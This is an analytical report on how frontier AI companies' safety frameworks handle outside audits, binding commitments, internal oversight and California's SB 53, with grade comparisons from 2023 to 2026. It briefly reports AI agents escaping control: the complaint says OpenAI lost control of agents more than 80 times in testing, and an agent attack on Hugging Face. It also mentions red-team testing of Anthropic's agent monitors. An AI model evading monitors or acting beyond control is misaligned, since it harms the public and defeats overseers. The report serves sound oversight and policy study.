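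The reason G42 did better is less clear. It promised "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", which is also a check on compliance. When G42 promised *internal* audits for the same purpose, the graders gave it only 25, partly because verifying compliance is different from assessing whether controls work. G42 also promised to seek outside advice on its capability and safeguard assessments, but so did Anthropic. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so some readers may prefer a 75 here, which would reduce G42's total by less than half a point.

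OpenAI earned its 50 differently, by requiring outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards. It doesn't commit to an audit of whether it follows the framework. The criterion mixes safeguard testing with compliance auditing, so a company can earn half marks for an "external audit" without letting anyone check that it kept its promises.

The law may soon matter more than these promises, because the companies it covers would have to arrange some outside scrutiny even if their frameworks left it optional. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

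### The promise nobody made

All twelve companies scored 0 on whether they promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. No framework contained even a loosely worded commitment to let third parties write their reports independently.

This would be one of the cheapest commitments on the list, since it requires no new staff or technology, but the company would give up control over bad news. Without it, an evaluator who finds a serious flaw may have to choose between staying silent and breaking a contract. If the evaluator stays silent, the public can't tell whether the evaluation found a problem.

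SaferAI's weights give companies little reason to make the promise. External audits count for about 13 times as much, even though an audit is of very little use to outsiders if the company can suppress it.

### What companies did in 2026

Outsiders got much more access to the companies' internal systems in 2026 than the frameworks graded in 2025 gave reason to expect. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have roughly the same access as an employee and usually work in the company's offices.

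METR also ran an exercise with several companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies had to approve any private information it disclosed.

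In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which version 3 of its policy requires every three to six months. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, along with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report. Both versions had an appendix explaining how they differed, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed.

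*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After its feedback, the reviewers changed some wording and improved their methodology but did not change their conclusions. In November, METR published a further review, which criticized the August report for understating how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR could evidently criticize Anthropic in public, but readers could see the earlier review in full only because Anthropic chose not to block or redact it.

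Anthropic had by then offered outside evaluators better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

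That right mattered almost immediately. In an assessment published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers learned METR's conclusion and that evidence was missing, but they could not check most of the reasoning.

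On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. A limited scope matters because an assessor allowed to examine only one system can't follow a problem into another.

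### What these arrangements would score

SaferAI grades frameworks, so it gives no marks for announcements or private contracts. The table's scores for the non-interference criterion are rough estimates on SaferAI's scale, not marks from SaferAI.

| Arrangement | What the company can do to a report | In the framework? | Estimated mark | Estimate if the same terms were in a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
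| METR's October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report | Veto it or redact any part | No | 0 | 0 |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Require certain redactions, but not veto it | No | 0 | 75 |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Redact confidential information and request delays | No | 0 | 50 |
| External review under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy | Keep confidential information out | Yes | 50 | 50 |

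Only the last of these would score now. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to letting external reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. The wording is firm, and every company scored 0 on this subject in 2025.

Anthropic's commitment to external review deserves about half marks because it applies to reviews of Risk Reports, while SaferAI's criterion covers any outside test of a model or its safeguards. Anthropic also has to commission a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can request a review at other times, but that review may be private.

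Version 3.4 was already in force when Anthropic produced its August report, yet METR's reviewers worked under a veto. This may not have broken the policy, since Anthropic may not have been conducting one of the full reviews the policy describes. But a grader who read only the policy would not have known about the veto.

The new reviews fix many of the problems that lost Anthropic marks for external audit. Anthropic still limits its annual compliance review to procedure, but external reviewers of a Risk Report must also assess the strength of the report's reasoning and say where they disagree. A grader could reasonably raise Anthropic's external audit score from 75 to 90 for this, which would add more to its total than full marks for non-interference.

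A company can remove the details of an unfixed security hole to protect people without interfering with an evaluation, but removing the conclusion that its security is poor protects the company instead. Charnock and colleagues propose a narrow right to redact sensitive information, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Publication delays need similar limits. A month's delay to fix a vulnerability is reasonable, but a delay until after a model's release could make a warning useless.

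Even when outside evaluators are completely free to publish their findings, the company may not act on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these findings (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the share they ignored may be lower than 86%, but outsiders can't tell which problems remain. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to publish which recommendations they will adopt and report on their progress.

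### Objections to letting auditors in

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for deeper audits. It recommends that auditors use private information to verify companies' safety claims, and that they examine the whole organization as well as individual models. Its many authors include two of SaferAI's graders, as well as staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies agreed to such audits.

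Companies object that auditors would see trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and argue that this is why the public needs auditors. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion, while the board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to attack their networks. This answers the objection about access well, but it is less satisfactory for readers, who have to trust the auditor whenever the company removes the evidence, as they had to with METR's November assessment.

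Giving more people access to a company's systems also creates security risks, because a spy could bribe or hack any of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues concede that on-site evaluators may see secrets by accident, but argue that a company can control access better in its own offices than over a remote connection. It can also vet the evaluators, supervise them and restrict where they work next. Anthropic's policy promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so showing them to a few outside reviewers would add little risk of a leak. Evaluators with access to live systems are a bigger concern and need the stricter controls.

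Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider the narrower job of checking whether a company follows its framework. They acknowledge that such reviews cost money, create security risks and may damage a company's reputation, and argue that practices from other industries can partly address these problems. Possible damage to reputation is a strange reason to avoid a review, though, because a company that follows its framework has much less to fear.

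The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to address. Anthropic notes in its policy that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for reviewing Risk Reports. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator that depends on a few companies for access may hesitate to offend them. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program, audit teams drawn from several organizations, and a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. They also define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They recommend that level as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and say the leading companies should soon aim for the next, where auditors rely less on what the company tells them. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, and only at the highest could an auditor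 rule out serious deception by the company.

Building all this will take years, so the shortage of auditors is a good reason to begin with narrower audits. It doesn't excuse the twelve zeros for non-interference, because a company can promise to let the auditors it already works with publish their findings, even if no others are available.

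## Binding commitments and internal oversight

An outside reviewer can show that a company broke a commitment only if the commitment was specific. Three things therefore determine whether a framework binds a company: whether it commits the company to specific acts, whether someone inside the company has the power to insist on them, and whether failing to do them has consequences. In the versions SaferAI graded, the wording was often vague, and few frameworks gave anyone the power to overrule the chief executive. California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, but when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, it cited older laws.

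### "Will" and "may"

Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for "may" than for "will". These pairs show the difference in practice.

| Subject | Firmer wording | Looser wording |
|---|---|---|
| Telling law enforcement about a threat | xAI, February 2025: notify them "immediately" | xAI, August 2025: "we may notify" |
| Updating the safety case | Google DeepMind, version 2.0: "will be updated through red-teaming" and new threat models | Google DeepMind, version 3.0: "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
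| Telling the government about a dangerous model | Anthropic, version 2.2: "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | Google DeepMind, version 3.0: aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" |

xAI would have broken the February version of its framework by waiting a week to call the police, but it could comply with the August version without ever calling them.

Even a commitment worded with "will" can leave a company unconstrained if the company also decides when it applies or what fulfills it. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". To show a breach, a critic would have to prove that Anthropic acted too slowly or that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and Anthropic had defined neither standard. Some commitments cover only future planning. Anthropic said it would develop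 plans to audit its security program, which it could do even if the plans were poor.

Stelling and colleagues recognize that loose wording may suit a company that uses its framework mainly to learn what works. Some people also argue that rigid commitments distort risk assessment. If a failed test would force a company to stop work for months, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model passed.

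This is a reasonable defense of flexibility about methods, since today's best test or filter may be obsolete in a year. It is much less persuasive for duties to notify, report or stop. For example, xAI could decide whether it would call the police without any advance in AI research.

### Promises to stop

Halting development is probably the most expensive thing a framework can require. METR counted eight companies that gave conditions for halting, but SaferAI's graders found that most companies lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50 on this criterion, and the other eight companies SaferAI graded scored 25 or less.

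OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its Critical thresholds, but it lost marks for not addressing whether it would withdraw a released model. This gap is significant because OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, so it could easily discover after release that a model is more dangerous than it thought.

Anthropic covered both cases in version 2.2. It would pause the training of more capable models, and it would withdraw a released model as a last resort. However, its language about released models was weaker, including the promise to "act promptly". (Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.)

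Meta clearly committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If a competitor's model could already enable the same scenario, Meta would not have to stop.

xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". This hardly commits xAI to anything, because it chooses whether to act and decides which risks are unjustifiable. The score of 50 seems too high, given that the graders meant to penalize discretionary language and OpenAI got the same mark for a much firmer promise. Lowering xAI's mark to 25 would reduce its total by less than one point.

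A stronger commitment might read like this invented example: "If a model crosses the threshold and our safeguards miss their target, we will stop training it within two days and withdraw any released version within a week. We will resume only after an outside tester confirms that the safeguards meet the target." An employee or a regulator could check whether the company did each of these things on time.

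OpenAI's response to Astra suggests that a company will sometimes accept costly delays. But outsiders cannot tell how many of those delays OpenAI would have accepted without a framework, especially since it was also under pressure from the Hugging Face incident.

### Risk measured against competitors

Meta's word "uniquely" is an example of a marginal-risk clause, a provision that judges a model by how much danger it adds to what competitors' models already make possible. Other leading companies have similar clauses:

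- **Anthropic** wrote in version 2.2 that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor's model was just as dangerous and less well protected, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk.
- **Google DeepMind** assesses its capability thresholds relative to "widely available" models. Version 3.0 also allows it to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with competitors' models.
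- **OpenAI** has a clause that lets it take competitors' practices into account when judging whether its safeguards are adequate.

The reasoning often makes sense for a single decision. If anyone can download a model without safeguards, putting strict filters on an equally capable one will prevent few attacks.

Each company's decision changes the baseline for the next. Suppose two companies each promise to add no more than one percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster. The first releases a model that brings the risk to 1%. The second measures from there and brings it to 2%, and the first company's next model brings it to 3%. After ten releases the risk is 10%, but neither company has broken its promise. A clause like Meta's also has a problem if two companies reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, because each can point to the other's model and conclude that its own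 enables nothing unique.

Stelling and colleagues report a reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes several of these companies. The Forum argues that static thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that the company might lose customers and influence without making the world much safer.

This explains why companies want such clauses, but it doesn't show that standards won't fall. If anything, the pressure it describes would make them fall. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need some way to coordinate, which seems right because no company can solve this problem by rewriting its own framework.

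A company could still write a less harmful clause. Anthropic's usefully committed the company, if it lowered its safeguards, to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. These conditions would make the clause embarrassing to use and might lead to rules that bind everyone. A company could also measure added risk from a fixed date, so that the baseline doesn't rise with each release. OpenAI does this when it decides which dangers to track, comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

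### Who can insist

A firm commitment may still fail if the only person who can enforce it is the executive who wants to break it. Banks and other high-risk businesses therefore separate the people who take risks from the people who check those risks. Stelling and colleagues looked for similar arrangements in the frameworks and found few.

| Arrangement | Highest marks | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
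| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75 | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25, eight at 0 |
| Management risk committee | G42 90 | Meta 25, Amazon 10, nine at 0 |
| Central team coordinating risk management | Nvidia 50 | Naver 25, Magic 10, nine at 0 |
| People who challenge management | G42, Nvidia and OpenAI 50 | Anthropic and Meta 25, seven at 10 or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50 | Anthropic and G42 25, Google DeepMind and xAI 10, seven at 0 |
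| Board risk committee | Naver and OpenAI 90 | Anthropic 25, nine at 10 or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75 | Google DeepMind 10, ten at 0 |
| Protected reporting by staff | Anthropic and G42 90 | Microsoft and xAI 75, eight at 25 or less |

The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and ensures the policy has enough resources. The graders withheld full marks because they couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them. The distinction matters because an officer who does both would be reviewing their own decisions.

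G42 was the only company with a high score for a management risk committee. The committee consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them has selling products as their main job, which should make it easier for the committee to recommend a delay.

Internal auditors check whether the company's controls work as management believes. Microsoft scored highest, with 50, because its framework falls under the company's "independent internal audit". It is unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks from Microsoft's models or only confirm that staff followed procedure. Seven companies scored 0, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

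These marks depend more on whether a role exists than on whether its holder can stop anything. OpenAI got 90 for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, even though OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without its participation. The graders took this into account in a separate mark, giving OpenAI 50 for challenging management. Nvidia comes closer to giving staff real power, because it describes risk teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene". But it doesn't spell out their roles, so an employee who wanted to stop a project might not know whom to contact.

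### The last word at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's executives normally make the decisions, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or require a different course of action "where necessary".

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination". They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment, along with the safeguards report and any internal or external feedback. The board approves changes to the policy, and the company consults the Trust about them. But the policy doesn't explicitly give either body the power to reverse a particular release.

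Anthropic scored 49% on governance overall and OpenAI scored 35%, but OpenAI's framework is clearer about who could overrule its executives. Any board can pressure or replace a chief executive, so the difference may be smaller in practice. An explicit power to overrule them still helps, because directors can block a release without a dispute over who runs the company.

Naver goes further by giving its board or risk management committee the final decision. But its framework scored only 10% overall and, by METR's count, has no capability thresholds, which leaves the directors few written standards to apply.

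A board also needs to learn about problems in time. Quarterly meetings might be enough to oversee planned releases, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. For incidents like this, someone much closer to the work needs the authority to shut a model down immediately.

### Staff who speak up

Employees often know that a company has broken a promise long before its directors or regulators do. Anthropic scored 90 for protecting employees. It promised to let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's conduct can go to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

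G42 also scored 90, for anonymous reporting and a promise to address reports promptly. xAI scored 75 for protecting whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI scored 25 because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise not to retaliate.

California law now provides some of what these frameworks leave out. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 prohibits retaliation, requires large frontier developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting channel, and entitles successful whistleblowers to attorneys' fees. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection.

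According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, employees who report must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated SB 53. Because a company violates SB 53 when it breaks its own framework, a precise framework gives employees firmer grounds for a complaint. For example, an employee can more easily show that the company skipped a promised quarterly test than that its testing was not "appropriate."

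### What California can fine

SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The penalty provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, failing to publish a compliant document, failing to report certain incidents, or making prohibited false or misleading statements. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect the fines.

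A single $1 million fine would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but the total could be larger if each failure counted separately. For example, a company that promised to test five models every three months and skipped a whole year would have missed 20 tests. It might owe up to $1 million if these counted as one violation, or up to $20 million if they counted as 20. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

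The state also has to find out about the violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 makes companies disclose what they intend to do but doesn't verify that they do it. Annual audits like those Illinois requires would help, but auditors can do little to verify a commitment that has no clear meaning.

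### Whether the law rewards vagueness

A cautious lawyer would recommend vague promises over specific ones, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague one. Suppose one company promises to test its models "every three months", another promises to test them "regularly", and both wait five months. The state could easily show that the first company broke its framework but would struggle to show that the second did. A company can also loosen a promise before breaking it, since SB 53 calls for companies to review and update their frameworks at least once a year.

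The law limits this strategy. A company must publish a compliant framework, and one too vague to explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds might not qualify. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky to publish a weak framework and then claim elsewhere to have strong safeguards.

How well these limits work depends on how much detail California demands. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces at the start of implementation. If California accepts a promise to set "appropriate" thresholds, companies can avoid fines by staying vague. Requiring testable thresholds would prevent that. The report also describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, which is another reason to demand detail. Regulators can learn whether quarterly testing works from companies that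 commit to it and report the results, but they will learn very little from a promise to test regularly.

So far, there is only weak evidence that California's SB 53 has made companies' safety frameworks vaguer. xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their wording shortly before the state enacted the law in 2025. They may have anticipated it, because legislators had been considering the bill since January, but they could also have had other reasons.

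Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues graded the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. Anthropic may have made the compliance framework less comprehensive to keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces, or it may simply have wanted a document that followed the statute's requirements.

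### Enforcement so far

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This possible violation would be fairly easy to check. The group's complaint would have been much weaker if OpenAI had promised only that it "may" publish the assessments. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, California's AI safety law, so it has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

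The California Attorney General was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September and said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

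The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53's penalty provision, even though SB 53 seems meant to punish companies for breaking their own policies. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. One likely reason for the gap is that the law's reporting duty for loss of control applies when someone dies or suffers bodily injury, a threshold poorly suited to cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

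An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does little to defend how OpenAI tested its models.

The outcome of California's lawsuit against OpenAI could change how much a company gains from vague promises. The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what it told them, so a company that said less about its safeguards would be harder to sue on those grounds. The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, because a company can endanger the public without making any. If California wins on that claim, a company won't be able to protect itself just by writing a weaker framework.

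## Grades from 2023 to 2026

Several reviews have graded Anthropic, the leading company, since 2023, but the changes in its grades are not good evidence that its policy got better or worse, because the graders changed what they read, how they marked it, or who did the marking. Anthropic scored 82% in a review in late 2023, the equivalent of 44% in SaferAI's first ratings in 2024, and 34% in SaferAI's 2025 study. The Future of Life Institute, however, raised its grade for Anthropic's safety framework from D+ in December 2024 to B- in July 2026.

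### The UK government's list

On October 27, 2023, shortly before it hosted the first international AI safety summit, the UK government published 42 practices that frontier AI companies should follow. Six companies released statements of their own policies the same day, at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, checked these statements against the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. For each practice, they gave a statement 2 points if it met the practice, 1 if it might and 0 if it failed, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked each score.

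| Company | Score | Approximate points | Where it lost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Auditing training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | No published framework yet |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished framework |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | No published framework yet |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Sharing information, including with auditors |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | Securing model weights and preventing misuse |

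OpenAI finished one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so changing one of its grades from "maybe" to "meets" would have made a three-way tie. Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have misread the section on data as being about user data, when the government meant training data in general.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but their scoring doesn't quite show that, because a "maybe" earned half credit. Anthropic could have reached 69 points by clearly meeting 27 practices and possibly meeting the other 15. A company that got a "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50%, more than Meta did.

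These percentages can't be compared with any later grade. Only one of the list's nine categories, "responsible capability scaling", covered safety frameworks, and only Anthropic had published a framework. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI would all have scored 0 under SaferAI's current method, because they had no document to grade. The list also included some easy items, such as conducting research to advance AI safety. All six companies met that item, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too broadly.

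In March 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with the UK guidance on capability scaling in more depth. One of IAPS's main recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies define verifiable risk thresholds for their safety levels. The 2023 review had listed capability scaling as one of Anthropic's strengths, mainly because Anthropic had a policy and its competitors didn't. The two evaluations are compatible, since the only company with a policy can still have thresholds that nobody can verify. But IAPS judged only one company, so we can't use its work to extend the 2023 ranking.

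### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on October 2, 2024. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI a 0.

The next round came out on July 17, 2025, and covered twelve companies. SaferAI rated all of them weak or very weak, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter. The table shows the five companies with scores from both rounds and the later study.

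| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 (44%) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | Very weak (14%) | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 | 18% | 16% |

Meta's 14%, equivalent to 0.7 out of 5, comes from MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), which presented Meta's 22% as an improvement on the previous year. Converting the scores to percentages makes the two rounds look comparable, with Anthropic down nine percentage points and Meta up eight.

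The conversion is misleading because the 2024 ratings also counted research papers and model cards, while the later ones counted only frameworks. A company that described a test for biological weapons in a research paper but not in its framework could have earned credit for it in 2024 and none in 2025, even if its practices had stayed the same.

The 2025 rules no longer counted evidence from outside the frameworks, which probably explains some of Anthropic's fall. Google DeepMind's score also fell, and OpenAI overtook it for second place. All three companies publish a lot of safety research outside their frameworks, but OpenAI had replaced its framework in April 2025, which may have made up for the excluded evidence. Nobody can separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new framework without grading the 2024 frameworks again under the 2025 rules.

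The effect of the rule change is easier to work out for two companies. Meta had no framework in October 2024, so its 14% must have come entirely from other documents. Under the 2025 rules it would have started from 0 and improved by 22 points instead of 8. xAI had published almost nothing about risk management, so it would have started from 0 under either set of rules. Its rise from 0 to 18% is therefore the only change between the two rounds that the new rules did not distort, and it shows only that xAI had written a framework in the meantime.

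The July 2025 ratings and the later study are much easier to compare, because both graded frameworks on 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the same kind of scale for the July round. Anthropic's version 2.2 had been in force since May, so its one-point drop probably came from graders rescoring the same text. Differences of about a point between these rounds therefore don't show that a framework changed. xAI's two-point drop might be slightly better evidence of a change, because Stelling and colleagues rescored some of its criteria after the company revised its framework in August.

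SaferAI has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026. Anyone who wants its current opinion of a company should look there.

### How the AI Safety Index grades frameworks

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index: the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a summer *AI Safety Index* (2025), a winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) and another summer *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute grades companies on six subjects, including their safety frameworks, how their models perform on safety benchmarks and how openly they share information, so a company's overall grade can change for reasons unrelated to its framework. Anthropic's overall score has barely changed since July 2025, at 2.64, 2.67 and then 2.66, while its framework grade rose from C to B-.

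The grading works like this:

1. The Institute's staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from public documents and a survey, and arrange it in grading sheets.
2. Outside experts read the sheets and give each company one letter for its framework. They can weigh the indicators however they like.
3. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them.
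4. It converts the average back to a letter. The published scores fit a rule of rounding down, so 2.65 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7.

Each of the Institute's reviewers makes a single overall judgment, unlike SaferAI's graders. One reviewer in 2025 gave more weight to risk treatment and governance, reasoning that understanding a risk hardly matters if nobody has the power to act on it. Another reviewer could reasonably have given the most weight to risk identification and reached different grades from the same evidence.

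Only a few people grade each subject. At least four reviewers graded every subject in the first edition, and the winter 2025 edition required at least three. If one of three reviewers changes a C to a B, the average rises by 0.33, which is enough to raise the company's published grade by a step. Rounding can also exaggerate tiny changes. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, and the scorecard accordingly shows a drop from C+ to C. (The text of the 2026 report still gives it a C+.)

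The panel had seven members in 2024, six in summer 2025, eight in winter 2025 and seven in 2026. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served on all four panels. Their grades alone would make a more consistent series if all four graded frameworks each time, but the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

### New indicators in 2025

The method changed most between the first two editions. In 2024, the grading sheet for frameworks had eight headings: risk domains, risk thresholds, model evaluations, decision making, risk mitigations, conditional pauses, adherence, and assurance. The last two are also category names in the GovAI rubric, and the Future of Life Institute credits work by GovAI and METR for the sheet's structure. This may be the closest anyone has come to grading companies with the GovAI rubric.

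In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute replaced these headings with SaferAI's four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. It gave reviewers SaferAI's analysis of each framework, but the reviewers still chose the grades. The Institute attributes the differences between its grades and SaferAI's to the weights its reviewers applied. Because the two groups now share so much material, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent graders.

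The 2024 edition also defined each letter grade for frameworks. A C meant that the framework "will probably protect society from unacceptable levels of risk", with some encouragement from outside oversight. A B required high confidence and strong outside oversight that ensured compliance. A D meant that the framework might protect society, or that the company had not finished writing it.

These definitions are so demanding that a reviewer who took them literally in 2026 could hardly have given any company close to a B, since few outsiders could ensure that a company complied with its framework. It seems likelier that some reviewers were rewarding Anthropic's framework for being detailed and better than its competitors' than that they had become much more confident in the company, which doesn't fit their comments. The Institute, however, asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards.

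### Framework grades in four editions

The table gives the framework grades, with the average scores for the three editions that published them.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.67) | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | D- (0.90) | C (2.00) | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- (0.80) | D+ (1.50) | C+ (2.45) | C |
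| Meta | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.62) | C- |
| xAI | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | D |
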